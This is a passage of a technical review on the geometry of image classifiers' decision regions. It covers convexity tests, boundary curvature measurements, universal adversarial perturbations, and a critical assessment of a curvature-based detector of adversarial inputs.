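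The loop-filling experiments also test convexity. Every point of the first patch is a mixture of the four corner images, with non-negative weights that add up to 1, so the patch would always pass without subdivision if the region were convex. It failed for 58.5 per cent of classes in Swin-T, the lowest share among the six networks, and for 93.5 per cent in DenseNet-121. In each failure, the network gave some mixture of four same-label images a different label, so at least these percentages of the regions are not convex. Passing would not prove that a region is convex, and Swaminathan and Akgün warn against reading the pass rate as the share of a region that is convex.

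These failures are compatible with paths that are only 0.01 per cent longer than a straight line, because a region is not convex if even one blend leaves it, however small the correction needed to bring that blend back. If thin needles pierce a ball of clay, many straight lines through the ball hit a needle, so the remaining clay is not convex, but a path can go round each needle with a tiny detour. Fawzi and colleagues illustrate this with a flat shape that has a dented outline but still contains an almost straight path between its far ends.

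The mixtures of three images form a triangle. If its sides lie in the region but its centre does not, the region has a hole in the plane of the triangle. A surface with the same edge can still avoid the centre by bulging out of that plane into other dimensions. The loop-filling results suggest that such a surface usually exists within the region. As with paths, though, the repairs may be small mainly because the networks are vulnerable to tiny perturbations.

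### Where a connected region must bend inward

If a connected region is not convex, its boundary must bend inward somewhere. This follows from a theorem, proved by Tietze and Nakajima in 1928, that any closed, connected and locally convex set in n-dimensional space is convex. A set is locally convex if each of its points has a small ball around it whose overlap with the set is convex.

Karshon and Bjorndahl, in *Revisiting Tietze-Nakajima*, give examples to show that a locally convex set can fail to be convex if it is not connected or not closed. The union of two disjoint closed balls is closed and locally convex but not connected. A disc with one point removed is connected and locally convex but not closed, and it is not convex because some segments between its points pass through the missing point.

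Their proof relies on shortest paths. They define the distance between two points of the set as the greatest lower bound on the lengths of paths between them that stay inside the set. Because the set is closed, it contains a midpoint that divides this distance exactly in half. Repeated halving gives a chain of points with ever smaller gaps, until any three neighbours lie in a ball whose overlap with the set is convex. The straight segments between these three points are then inside the set, so the middle point must lie on the segment between the other two, since otherwise that segment would be a shortcut. The whole chain is therefore straight, and the segment between the original points lies in the set.

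To apply the theorem to a decision region, we first add the region's boundary, which makes the region closed and keeps it connected. This can fill only gaps with no thickness, such as a single missing point. If the resulting set is not convex, local convexity must fail at one of its points. That point must be on the boundary, because every interior point has a ball around it that lies inside the region, and balls are convex. In a region shaped like the letter U, local convexity fails along the curve at the bottom of the gap but holds along the straight sides of the arms and the rounded outer edge.

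When the boundary is smooth, this means that it must curve into the region somewhere, in at least one direction. *Bound sets for a class of φ-Laplacian operators* (2020), a paper on differential equations, uses the theorem in the opposite direction, to prove that certain sets defined by a smooth inequality are convex by checking only small neighbourhoods of their boundary points. In a ReLU network, a region is a union of flat-sided pieces, as *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) describes. Its boundary is therefore flat except where two faces meet, and the inward bend is a crease or corner there that points into the region.

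The theorem does not give the position, number or depth of the inward bends. Experimenters usually measure curvature at the boundary points closest to natural inputs, and a region could curve outward at all of those points while bending inward elsewhere. The mixture experiments therefore do not predict the sign of the curvature near a photograph.

### Convex regions inside the network

A classifier has decision regions at each layer as well as in the input space. Each layer turns the input into a new list of numbers, called its internal representation, and the remaining layers classify that list. A class's decision region at a layer is the set of representations that the remaining layers assign to that class.

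In a standard network, decision regions are always convex in the last layer before the scores, because only a linear classifier follows it. The regions can still be non-convex in the input space, because the mapping from the input to that layer is nonlinear.

The "out of range" classifier from the opening section shows how different the input space and the hidden space can be. Its hidden units compute h₁ = max{x, 0} and h₂ = max{−x, 0}, and it outputs A when h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1. The region for A is a half-plane in the plane of h₁ and h₂, so it is convex there, but in the input space it is two separate pieces. Readings of 1.5 and −1.5 have the representations (1.5, 0) and (0, 1.5), and the point halfway between these, (0.75, 0.75), is also in the half-plane. But no reading has that representation, since at least one of the two units always outputs zero, so the segment between the two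 representations doesn't correspond to a path in the input space.

Tětková and colleagues measured convexity at every stage of networks for images, speech, text, human movement and microscope pictures of blood cells. They were motivated by the cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors's proposal that natural concepts occupy convex regions in the mental spaces people use to judge similarity. For their first measure, they took pairs of representations with the same predicted label, placed 10 evenly spaced points on the segment between each pair, and ran each point through the rest of the network. The score is the share of points that keep the label. Applied to the pixels themselves, this would be almost the same test as mixing two images.

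Their second measure allows for representations that lie on a curved surface, where a straight segment may pass through points that no input maps to. They link each data point to its 10 nearest neighbours, find the shortest route through these links between two points of a class, and calculate the share of intermediate points that belong to the class. The two measures had a correlation of 0.57. Even in the last layer, where the first measure must be 100 per cent, the second was sometimes considerably lower.

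The networks first learned from unlabelled data and were then fine-tuned, or trained further on a specific labelled task. Both scores were well above what random labels would give, and they generally rose after fine-tuning. Tětková and colleagues also checked whether the convexity of a class before fine-tuning predicted how reliably the network recognised that class afterwards. It did, with correlations of 0.22 for the route-based measure and 0.24 for the straight-line one. They call this a strong association, but a correlation of 0.24 accounts for only about 6 per cent of the variation in recognition between classes.

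The study appeared in *Nature Communications* in 2025. In *Peeking inside AI brains*, a notice from the Technical University of Denmark, Jensen (2025) describes the finding as a general rule that more convex regions lead to better learning of a specialist task. The correlations in the 2023 preprint support such a tendency, but not a reliable prediction for a single class. In *Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks*, a related study of vision transformers, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) found that convexity correlates with how closely a network's representations match human behaviour.

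Similar evidence suggests that the topology of data becomes simpler as the data passes through a network. The survey *Topology Applied to Machine Learning* describes experiments in which Naitzat and colleagues applied persistent homology to a data set at successive layers and found fewer persistent features in later layers. A network can therefore have simple regions in its final layers, whatever shape those regions have in input space.

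Convexity inside a network therefore does not determine the shape of its decision regions in input space, where adversarial perturbations take place. Some architectures force one class's region to be convex in input space, but ordinary networks guarantee convexity only at the last layer. Vulnerable and robust networks share that guarantee, so it cannot explain why their robustness differs.

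## Curvature of the decision boundary near natural inputs

The shape of a decision region matters most for adversarial examples where its boundary comes closest to real photographs. The shortest adversarial perturbation r(x) of an input x ends at the nearest boundary point, z = x + r(x), so researchers usually measure curvature there.

### Normal, principal and mean curvature

Let F be the logit of x's class minus the logit of the rival class across the boundary at z. F is positive on x's side and zero on the boundary. At z, its gradient ∇F is perpendicular to the boundary and points towards x's side, so a direction v is tangent to the boundary there if it is perpendicular to ∇F.

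The plane through z that contains ∇F and v cuts the boundary in a curve. The normal curvature in direction v is the curvature of that curve at z, which is 1 divided by the radius of the best-fitting circle, with a plus or minus sign. Fawzi and colleagues compute it as

κ(z, v) = vᵀHv / (‖v‖² ‖∇F(z)‖),

where H is the Hessian of F, the table of its second derivatives at z. Dividing by ‖∇F‖ makes the result independent of the scale of the logits. If all logits double, H and ∇F both double, and neither the boundary nor κ changes.

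The principal directions are mutually perpendicular tangent directions. The first has the largest normal curvature, and each later one has the largest among directions perpendicular to all the earlier ones. In d dimensions there are d − 1 principal directions, and their normal curvatures are called the principal curvatures. The mean curvature is the average of the principal curvatures, which equals the average normal curvature over all tangent directions.

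A sphere of radius R illustrates the sign convention. If the region of x is the inside of the sphere, we can take F(x) = R² − ‖x‖², which is positive there. On the boundary its gradient has length 2R and its Hessian is −2 times the identity matrix, so κ = −2/(2R) = −1/R in every tangent direction. If the region of x is the outside, F(x) = ‖x‖² − R², and the same calculation gives κ = +1/R. Negative curvature therefore means that the region of x bulges outward, and positive curvature means that the rival's region bulges towards x.

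The curvature κ has a lower bound at z, the boundary point nearest to x. A ball around x whose radius is the margin r lies inside x's region and touches the boundary at z. The boundary cannot curve around x more tightly than this ball does, so κ is at least −1/r in every direction at z. Positive curvature has no such limit, because another class's region can end in an arbitrarily sharp tip.

The eigenvalues of PHP/‖∇F‖ are the d − 1 principal curvatures, plus a zero for the direction n. Here n = ∇F/‖∇F‖ is the unit normal, and the matrix P = I − nnᵀ removes the part of a vector along n. Both versions of the paper by Fawzi and colleagues print P as I − ∇F∇Fᵀ, which is correct only if the gradient has length 1.

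On a sphere of radius 1 in three dimensions, seen from inside, the gradient has length 2, so the printed formula multiplies the normal part by 1 − 4 = −3 instead of removing it. The formula therefore gives a false curvature of −9 alongside the two true curvatures of −1. The error may exist only in print. If it was also in the code, it would have shifted only a few places in a list of thousands of curvatures, but it could have badly distorted their mean.

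### Flat in most directions

Fawzi and colleagues measured the principal curvatures of the decision boundary for two small convolutional networks, LeNet and NiN (Network in Network), trained on CIFAR-10. For each of 1,000 random validation images, they computed all the principal curvatures at the nearest boundary point, then averaged the resulting profiles. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 dimensions, so each boundary point has 3,071 principal curvatures.

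The large majority of the curvatures were close to zero. The rest were both positive and negative, but the profile was skewed towards negative values, so the region is rounded outward overall near a typical photograph. Fawzi and colleagues report the same asymmetry for other images and networks and on ImageNet, and used it to build a detector of adversarial inputs.

Near-flatness in most directions is compatible with an earlier theoretical result by Poole and colleagues (2016), which showed that the largest principal curvatures grow exponentially with depth in networks with random weights. That result concerns only the most curved directions, and a boundary can bend very sharply in a few directions while staying flat in thousands of others.

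### Curved directions that images share

The few curved directions are similar from one image to the next. Fawzi and colleagues took the most curved principal directions at the boundary points of 100 training images and extracted the directions that best summarised the collection (the leading singular vectors). Near 1,000 validation images not used in the selection, the boundary was much more curved along these shared directions than along random ones. The first few shared directions, viewed as images, are small striped patches, like the edge detectors that image networks often learn in their first layer.

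The first 200 shared directions span a subspace that Fawzi and colleagues call S. Random noise inside S changed LeNet's labels far more often than noise of the same size perpendicular to S. They also measured how much of various perturbations lies in S by dividing the length of the part inside S by the total length. The square of this ratio is the share of the perturbation's squared length that lies in S.

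| Perturbation | Ratio, LeNet | Ratio, NiN | Share of squared length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 0.64 | 0.60 | 41% and 36% |
| Random | 0.25 | 0.25 | 6% |
| Image gradient (a small shift of the picture) | 0.22 | 0.24 | 5% and 6% |
| Difference between two images | 0.10 | 0.09 | 1% |

A random vector should have a ratio of about √(200/3,072), or 0.255, which matches the measurement. More than half of the squared length of an adversarial perturbation lies outside S, but S has only 200 dimensions and the rest of the space has 2,872. The squared length per dimension is therefore 8 to 10 times as large in S as outside it. Differences between two images have little component in S, which fits the earlier finding that the label stays the same along nearly straight paths between images.

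Fawzi and colleagues conclude that a network is vulnerable along the directions in which its boundary curves. The overlap between adversarial perturbations and S does not show that curvature causes the vulnerability. An adversarial perturbation r(x) is perpendicular to the boundary at its end point z, while the principal directions at z are tangent to the boundary, so r(x) has no component along the curved directions there. Its overlap with S must come from directions in which the boundary curves near other images.

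A common cause could produce this pattern. If the first layer multiplies the input by a weight matrix W and the rest of the network computes G, then F(x) = G(Wx), with gradient Wᵀ∇G and Hessian WᵀH_G W, where H_G is the Hessian of G. If W amplifies some input directions and nearly ignores others, F tends to have both steep slopes and large second derivatives along the amplified directions. The steep slopes would make perturbations short and the large second derivatives would make boundaries bend, without either causing the other. The striped patches fit this explanation, but Fawzi and colleagues did not test it.

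### One perturbation for many images

Shared curvature can directly help an attacker who wants a universal perturbation, a single perturbation that changes the labels of most images. In *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017) proved conditions under which small universal perturbations exist. They call the relevant curvature positive, but it is negative in the convention used here because the region containing x is the rounded one.

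In the plane that contains r(x) and a tangent direction v, suppose the margin is 1 and the region of x lies inside a disc of radius R that touches the boundary at z. If x moves sideways, parallel to v, it leaves the disc after a distance of √(R² − (R − 1)²) = √(2R − 1), which is about 14 for R = 100. If the boundary were flat, x could move any distance sideways without crossing it. The sideways move works in both directions, v and −v, so it doesn't matter which way r(x) points for a particular image. If the boundary near many images curves along the same v, one perturbation can push most of them across.

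The theorem makes this precise for a subspace of m dimensions. It assumes that, for almost every image, the region lies inside such a disc with curvature of size at least κ in all but a fraction β of the directions in the subspace. Then some vector of length at most

κ⁻¹ √(2 ln(2/δ)/m) + κ^(−1/2)

changes the label of all but a fraction δ + β of images, with lengths again in units of the margin. The second term is the sideways move. The first allows for vectors that point partly away from an image's nearest boundary, a problem that shrinks as m grows because a random vector in a large subspace is nearly perpendicular to any given r(x). The proof works by drawing vectors at random from the subspace, so it also supplies a method of attack.

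Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attacked LeNet with random perturbations along directions in which the decision boundary is strongly curved. They found these directions by computing the average Hessian along the boundary from 100 training images and taking its leading eigenvectors. Random vectors from the small subspace spanned by these eigenvectors changed the labels of nearly 85 per cent of validation images. They were one fifth as long as ordinary random noise must be to fool the classifier on most images. An earlier algorithm for universal perturbations had a similar success rate but needed at least 2,000 training images. Its perturbations also pointed in strongly curved directions, although it does not use curvature.

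The result also explains the known findings that universal perturbations vary widely and transfer between networks. Any random vector in the subspace works as a universal perturbation, which may be why retraining a network on a few of them had not made it much more robust. As for transfer, the subspaces for LeNet and NiN, for example, had several directions nearly in common.

Universal perturbations can also exist when the decision boundaries are flat, as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues prove in a separate theorem. If the perturbations r(x) for different images lie almost in a subspace of m dimensions, then adding or subtracting a single vector, with a length of order √m margins, changes the label of most images. In a linear classifier with 10 classes, all boundaries are flat and the subspace has at most 9 dimensions, so a vector a few margins long can be enough. In deep networks, the perturbations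 r(x) spread over many more dimensions, and the bound becomes too weak to explain how small universal perturbations are. In a control experiment, random vectors from the subspace of the r(x) fooled fewer images than vectors from the curved subspace.

They present their account as the opposite of theories that attribute adversarial vulnerability to low flexibility or excessive linearity. They have a good case for universal perturbations, because the theorem gives a mechanism and the attack it predicts works. However, the theorem requires the region to stay inside a disc over the whole length of the perturbation, and most of their measurements give the curvature only at z. The account also takes the margin as given, so it doesn't explain why each image has a short adversarial perturbation of its own.

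### Curvature in networks made of flat pieces

The formula for κ fails for most networks in common use. Balestriero, Cosentino and colleagues show in *The Geometry of Deep Networks* (2019) that networks built from ReLU, leaky ReLU, max-pooling and similar operations apply a single affine function (a linear function plus a constant) within each flat-sided cell of the input space. The Hessian is therefore zero at almost every boundary point, so the formula gives zero curvature there, however round the region looks from a distance. The boundary bends only at the creases between cells, where the second derivatives do not exist.

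The decision boundary of a ReLU network is made of flat pieces, like a polygon with 1,000 equal sides drawn round a circle. The polygon has zero curvature except at its corners, where it turns by 0.36 degrees, but these turns add up to 360 degrees, the same total as for the circle. One can estimate the circle's curvature by comparing the polygon's direction at two points a distance h apart and dividing the change by h. This finite-difference method works well if h spans many sides, but if h is much shorter than one side, the answer is usually zero. The curvature measured this way on a ReLU network therefore depends on h.

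The 2017 version of the study by Fawzi and colleagues does not explain how they avoided a zero Hessian. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier methods and reports that Fawzi and colleagues used a finite-difference approximation, described in their 2019 work on curvature regularisation. Other researchers avoided the problem by using smooth activation functions. Poole and colleagues used them in networks with random weights, and in 2019 Golden and colleagues substituted them into trained networks without retraining.

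Paiton and colleagues trained their networks from scratch with the exponential linear unit, or ELU. ELU leaves positive inputs unchanged, as ReLU does, but in its standard form it replaces a negative input t with eᵗ − 1, which levels off as t becomes more negative. Its second derivative exists everywhere except at zero and is positive for negative inputs, so the Hessian can measure curvature. They report that using ELU instead of ReLU had little effect on accuracy, and they leave ReLU networks for future work.

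### The 2026 measurements

Paiton and colleagues measured distances as well as curvature. They used two residual networks, ResNet-50 and the larger WideResNet-70-16, each in a normally trained and an adversarially trained version. They tested these on 100 CIFAR-10 test images that the networks classified correctly. For each image, an optimiser searched for the shortest perturbation that changed the label, then for the shortest one perpendicular to the first, and so on, for up to 50 perpendicular directions. The search is approximate, so the boundary may be closer to an image than the search found.

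The table gives the accuracy of the two ResNet-50 networks after perturbations of a fixed length in the first and tenth directions. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so a length of 0.25 corresponds to a root-mean-square change of about one grey level out of 255.

| Length | Normal, first direction | Normal, tenth direction | Adversarially trained, first direction | Adversarially trained, tenth direction |
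|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 95% | 91% | 91% |
| 0.1 | 51% | 84% | 86% | 91% |
| 0.25 | 2% | 10% | 80% | 91% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 65% | 87% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 36% | 74% |

In the normal network, a perturbation of length 0.5 crosses the boundary in all ten directions for every image tested. Paiton and colleagues also drew random directions between the ones they had found and located the boundary along each. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly as they added dimensions. They take this as evidence against two older ideas, that adversarial examples are isolated points and that they come from sharp spikes in the boundary. The distances exclude directions in which the path reached the limits of valid pixel values before the boundary. For the normal network, this excluded up to 60 per cent of the sample, so the averages somewhat understate the distance to the boundary.

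On MNIST, the distance to the boundary grew much faster across successive directions. A perturbation of length 2 reduced the normal network's accuracy to 2 per cent in the first direction but only to 94 per cent in the tenth. For more than 95 per cent of MNIST images, the optimiser found fewer than 30 directions. The claim that the boundary stays close throughout a large subspace therefore depends mainly on the CIFAR-10 results.

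Paiton and colleagues computed every principal curvature at the boundary points for 50 of the images, using 10 directions per image. Curvature was smaller where the boundary separates two test images than at the adversarial boundary points. All the points had both positive and negative principal curvatures, and the boundary bent more within the subspace of adversarial directions than within random subspaces. In the normally trained networks, the mean curvature near natural images tended to be negative, as Fawzi and colleagues had found. Adversarial training made the boundary flatter, especially close to the images.

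### Checking the formula and the sign

Paiton and colleagues argue that earlier formulas for boundary curvature are wrong. Their own formula treats a small part of the boundary as the graph of a function of d − 1 variables and applies the standard curvature formula for graphs. They tested the competing formulas on spheres of radius R, where every principal curvature has magnitude 1/R. Their formula was correct to within rounding error. The formula in Moosavi-Dezfooli's 2019 doctoral thesis, which omits the unit normal, had an average error of 150,000 on a sphere of radius 10 in ten dimensions, where the correct magnitude is 0.1.

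The formula of Poole and colleagues uses the unit normal, but Paiton and colleagues count it as incorrect too. Its average errors in their table all equal 1/(dR), exactly the error that would result if d − 1 of the curvature values were right and the last were the zero that belongs to the normal direction. With 3,072 dimensions, one extra zero changes the mean curvature by about 0.03 per cent. Normalising the gradient is therefore essential, but removing the extra zero hardly affects the results for images.

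The sign of their result is uncertain. They define positive curvature as the boundary bowing towards x, as this report does, but they also remark that curvature at the closest boundary point can be positive only if its radius exceeds the distance to the boundary. By the argument about the ball around x, that limit applies to negative curvature under this definition. The sphere test cannot resolve the conflict because it ignores signs. Their data independently confirm the outward rounding that Fawzi and colleagues reported if the remark is simply a mistake, but contradict it if the computed values have the opposite sign.

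The signs of the published curvatures could be checked against the lower limit of −1/margin. A typical image in the normal ResNet-50 has a margin of a little over 0.1, so no principal curvature at its closest boundary point should be much below −10. If values far below that occur, the signs are reversed.

### Training method and architecture

Paiton and colleagues conclude that the training method affects distance and curvature much more than architecture or test accuracy does. ResNet-50 and WideResNet-70-16 had similar distances when trained normally. When trained adversarially, the larger network had somewhat larger distances, but the difference was small compared with the effect of adversarial training. On MNIST, networks trained from five random starting points gave consistent results.

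The comparison of architectures is narrow because both are residual networks, and the researchers measured the curvature of the larger one on only 10 images and 8 directions to limit computation. The two networks also differed in one measurement, which recorded the classes across the boundary in the first 50 directions and how evenly they were spread. Adversarial training made the spread more even for 8 of the 10 classes in ResNet-50, but for only 6 in the larger network. For cats, it made the spread more even in one network and less even in the other.

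### Does flattening make a network robust?

Adversarial training increases the margin and lowers the curvature, and Paiton and colleagues report that vulnerability and curvature go together. Some of this link would appear even if the shape of the regions never changed. Curvature is 1 divided by a length, so if training simply stretched the region around each image to eight times its size, margins would be eight times as large and curvatures one eighth as large. In the table above, the margin of a typical image rises from a little over 0.1 to between 0.5 and 1, so stretching alone could reduce curvature several-fold. Paiton and colleagues compare curvatures without correcting for this effect. Multiplying each curvature by the margin would remove it and show whether the boundary also becomes flatter in shape.

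In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) tested whether reducing curvature directly improves robustness. They studied the curvature of the loss as a function of the input, rather than the curvature of the decision boundary. They found that adversarial training greatly reduces this curvature, then added a penalty on it to ordinary training. They report that the resulting networks were about as robust as adversarially trained ones. This is better evidence than a correlation that curvature affects robustness, though the penalty may also change other properties of the network, such as how steeply its scores change near an image.

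The curvature of the loss also differs from the curvature of the boundary. A two-class linear classifier F(x) = wᵀx + b has a flat boundary, but its cross-entropy loss, log(1 + e^(−F)), is curved. On the boundary, the second derivative of the loss in the direction of w is ‖w‖²/4. Doubling w and b quadruples this value without moving the boundary. A penalty on the curvature of the loss can therefore change how confident a network is without changing any decision region. Measurements by Paiton and colleagues in 2026 add evidence that adversarial training flattens the boundary itself.

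Other researchers have lowered curvature through the network's design. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that activation functions with low curvature largely prevent a common problem in which a network's robustness on new data gets worse as adversarial training continues. Earlier work had found that standard regularisation did not prevent this. Low curvature improved adversarial training here rather than replacing it.

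*Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) uses curvature to certify robustness, which means proving that no perturbation shorter than some length, the certified radius, changes the label. It proposes training penalties that encourage a large certified radius or reduce an upper bound on the curvature of the whole network. If no layer can increase distances, that upper bound is the sum of the layers' curvature bounds.

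Flattening F can enlarge the radius that such a certificate guarantees, but only up to a limit. Let g be the length of the gradient of F at x, and suppose the gradient changes by at most M per unit of distance. After a step of length ε, F is at least F(x) − gε − ½Mε², so the label cannot change to the rival's while this expression is positive. With F(x) = 1 and g = 2, the guaranteed radius is about 0.37 for M = 4 and 0.45 for M = 1. With no curvature, it is 0.5, which is F(x)/g, the distance to a flat boundary. To guarantee a larger radius, training has to raise F(x) or reduce g.

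## Telling adversarial from natural inputs by curvature

Adding the smallest perturbation r(x) that changes the label of a photograph x gives an adversarial example x′ = x + r(x), which lies on or just beyond the decision boundary. The photograph and x′ are therefore on opposite sides of the same small piece of boundary. Near natural images, that piece is usually rounded outward, with negative mean curvature, so it should have positive mean curvature when measured from the side of x′. In 2017, Fawzi and colleagues used this sign change to build a detector that needs no adversarial examples for training.

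### One surface, two signs

The reversal happens because F is the logit of the input's own class minus the logit of the rival class. The network gives x′ the rival's label, so for x′ the two logits swap places and F becomes −F. In the formula for normal curvature, this changes the sign of the Hessian H but not the length of the gradient, so every normal curvature changes sign, and so does the mean curvature.

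Negative curvature near natural images of both classes seems contradictory, because a boundary that is rounded outward for one class is dented inward for the other. In his doctoral thesis, *Geometry of adversarial robustness of deep networks*, Moosavi Dezfooli (2019) answers that natural images are so sparse in the input space that two of them never lie exactly opposite each other across the boundary.

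For example, a wavy line could divide the plane, with class A below it and class B above. If the images of A lie just under the crests and those of B just above the troughs, each class's region bulges outward around its images, so the curvature is negative for both classes. An adversarial example made from an image of B lies just under a trough, where A's region has a dent and contains no natural images.

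The detector therefore relies on natural images lying away from the places where their own region bends inward. By the Tietze–Nakajima theorem, every connected region that is not convex has such places. Paiton and colleagues found less mean curvature where the boundary separates two test images than at adversarial boundary points, which fits the picture of the wavy line. Curvature at a boundary point between two natural images has opposite signs when measured from each image's side, so it cannot be generally biased towards negative values there.

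Fawzi and colleagues checked the sign of the mean curvature on CIFAR-10, using DeepFool to compute the perturbations.

| | LeNet | NiN |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images with negative mean curvature | 97% | 94% |
| Adversarial images with positive mean curvature | 96% | 93% |

The 2017 preprint and the thesis both print this table with the signs reversed, which contradicts their text. The second row adds little independent evidence. If x′ is almost on the boundary, its nearest boundary point is the one already used for x, and the curvature there must have the opposite sign.

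### Estimating the curvature at an input

Computing every principal curvature is not feasible for ImageNet photographs, because the Hessian H in 150,528 dimensions has about 23 billion entries. Fawzi and colleagues instead estimate the mean curvature by averaging vᵀGv over random unit vectors v, where G = PHP/‖∇F‖ is the matrix whose eigenvalues include the principal curvatures. This requires only products of H with a vector. The product Hv is the rate at which the gradient of F changes as the input moves along v, so a program can compute it without storing H.

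The estimate is precise in high dimension. For a random unit vector v, the standard deviation of vᵀGv is √(2/(d + 2)) times the standard deviation of the eigenvalues of G. This factor is about 2.6 per cent for CIFAR-10 and 0.4 per cent for ImageNet. Averaging over T directions divides the standard deviation of the estimate by √T, so a few directions are enough unless the mean curvature is very small compared with the spread of the principal curvatures.

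They also evaluate G at the input itself instead of at the nearest boundary point, which avoids a separate search for every rival class. This gives the curvature of the level surface of F through the input, where F is a nonzero constant. At distance s from the centre of a sphere of radius R, and inside it, the result is −1/s instead of −1/R, which has the right sign but the wrong size. The approximation is good for x′ and its original class, because x′ is almost on the boundary with that class. It is worse for a natural image well inside its region, and for rival classes whose boundaries are far away.

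For an input with label k and a threshold t, the procedure is as follows.

1. For every other class i, form F_i = f_k − f_i.
2. Estimate the mean curvature κ̄_i of F_i at the input from T random directions.
3. Average κ̄_i over all the other classes.
4. If the average is below t, accept the label k.
5. Otherwise, report the input as adversarial and return the class with the largest κ̄_i as the recovered label.

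The published algorithm differs from the steps above in two places, and both must be slips. It defines F_i as f_i − f_k, which would make the curvature positive for natural images and so reverse the test. It also sets the output to "not perturbed" in both branches. The steps above follow from the convention that an outward-rounded region has negative curvature.

Step 5 works because the region of the original class bulges towards x′, so the curvature for that class should be clearly positive. If we ignore the division by the gradient's length, κ̄_i is largest for the class whose logit curves downward most strongly around the input, as a logit does near a peak. The recovered label is therefore roughly the class whose logit still has a peak near the input, even though another class's logit is now slightly higher.

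The average in step 3 has a weaker justification. On ImageNet it has 999 terms, and the reversal determines the sign of only one of them, the term for the original class. The other 998 compare the wrong class with classes that may be unrelated to the picture. The detector works, so the average evidently carries information, but the reversal alone does not explain why.

### Results on ImageNet

Fawzi and colleagues tested the detector on GoogLeNet, CaffeNet and VGG-19, again with DeepFool perturbations. With a higher threshold t, the detector passes more natural images but misses more adversarial ones. At the best threshold, it was more than 95 per cent accurate on GoogLeNet. They report that it did better than SafetyNet, another detector from 2017. With t = 0, the recovered label was correct for 92 per cent of adversarial images on GoogLeNet, 88 per cent on CaffeNet and 74 per cent on VGG-19.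 A random guess among the other 999 classes would be correct about 0.1 per cent of the time.

All three networks use ReLU, so the curvature estimates must come from finite differences and depend on the step length. The description of the detector does not specify this length, so anyone repeating the experiment would have to choose it.

Random guessing is also too weak a baseline for label recovery. At the boundary point nearest to x, the original and new classes tie for the highest score, so just beyond that point the original class must come second. If the perturbation is minimal, returning the class with the second-highest score would therefore recover nearly every label without measuring curvature. VGG-19's 74 per cent looks much less impressive against this baseline.

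A network's two highest scores are almost exactly tied on a minimal adversarial example. Such ties should be uncommon among photographs that the network classifies confidently, so a detector could look for them directly. *GraphRectify* (2026), a study of how to transfer detectors from one network to another, lists existing methods based on confidence, including some that use the highest softmax probability. Fawzi and colleagues did not compare their detector with a rule based on the two highest scores, so their results do not show how much curvature improves detection over using the scores alone.

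A detector with 95 per cent accuracy can also raise mostly false alarms. Suppose it catches 95 per cent of adversarial inputs and wrongly flags 5 per cent of natural ones. If one input in 1,000 is adversarial, only about 2 per cent of the flagged inputs are adversarial. Label recovery makes false alarms more harmful. The recovered label always differs from the network's own, so every correctly classified photograph that the detector flags would end up with a wrong label.

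### Perturbations longer than the minimum

For GoogLeNet, Fawzi and colleagues also multiplied each perturbation by 2 and by 5. Detection became less accurate as the factor grew, which they attribute to the detector's reliance on local geometry. If the boundary is nearly flat over these distances, doubling the perturbation puts the adversarial image as far past the boundary as the original photograph was from it, and multiplying by 5 puts it four times that far past. The curvature at the input is then that of a level surface deep inside the wrong class's region, and that surface need not resemble the boundary the perturbation crossed.

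Even in an ideal case, the curvature signal weakens as the perturbation grows. Suppose the photograph lies inside a ball of radius 2, one unit from the centre, where the unit of length is the margin. The minimal perturbation ends on the surface, where the curvature measured from outside is 1/2. Doubling the perturbation reduces the estimate to 1/3, and making it five times as long reduces the estimate to 1/6. A real boundary is much less regular than a sphere, so other bends can outweigh the remaining signal, or the perturbation may enter another class's region before it ends.

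Perturbations of this length can still be hard to see. For the normally trained ResNet-50 that Paiton and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10, five times the typical margin is a little over 0.5, a root-mean-square change of between two and three grey levels out of 255. Universal perturbations can be longer still. Moosavi Dezfooli reports one for CaffeNet that changed the labels of 67 per cent of validation images and describes it as "not very perceptible", although its root-mean-square size is about five grey levels. A universal perturbation does not follow the shortest route out of any particular image's region, so there is no reason to expect the perturbed image to lie just across the boundary.

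Fawzi and colleagues present the curvature test's restriction to small perturbations as a strength when the test is combined with detectors that handle larger ones, because earlier studies had found very small perturbations the hardest to detect. This is a reasonable role for the test, though checking for nearly tied scores could detect many of the same perturbations with less computation.

### Whether the asymmetry holds for every network

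The detector also needs the curvature to be negative near each natural image, but much of the evidence concerns averages. On CIFAR-10, 3 per cent of natural images for LeNet and 6 per cent for NiN did not have negative mean curvature, so a threshold of zero at the boundary would flag them as adversarial. The newer measurements by Paiton and colleagues show only a tendency, and this support is provisional because of the doubt about their sign convention. They found bends of both signs at every boundary point they measured, so the test depends on the balance between them. That balance depends on the directions chosen, since the average can be negative over all directions but positive over a particular subspace.

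Adversarial training changes that balance, but the original experiments can't show how because they used standard networks. Moosavi Dezfooli found that a few extra epochs of training on DeepFool examples greatly reduced the curvature of a ResNet-18's decision boundary, both on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs. This agrees with later measurements by Paiton and colleagues.

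The detector could still work with a flatter boundary. If training divided every principal curvature by eight, the mean would keep its sign, and a threshold of zero would separate the same images as before. Detection would become less accurate if the negative mean shrank faster than the spread of the curvatures, because the sign estimated from random directions would then be less reliable. It would also become less accurate if the curvature changed a lot between a natural image and the boundary, which is now farther away. Running the detector on normal and adversarially trained versions of the same network, with each image's perturbation scaled to that image's margin, would show whether accuracy falls.

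### Informed attackers and later detectors

DeepFool does not account for detectors, so the published accuracy applies only to attackers who do not know about the curvature test or do not try to avoid it. According to *GraphRectify*, evaluations have shown that informed attackers can often bypass detectors that look reliable against uninformed ones. Its final evaluation therefore includes attacks that take the detector into account. The results on GoogLeNet, CaffeNet and VGG-19 include no such attacks, so they do not show that the curvature detector makes a classifier secure.

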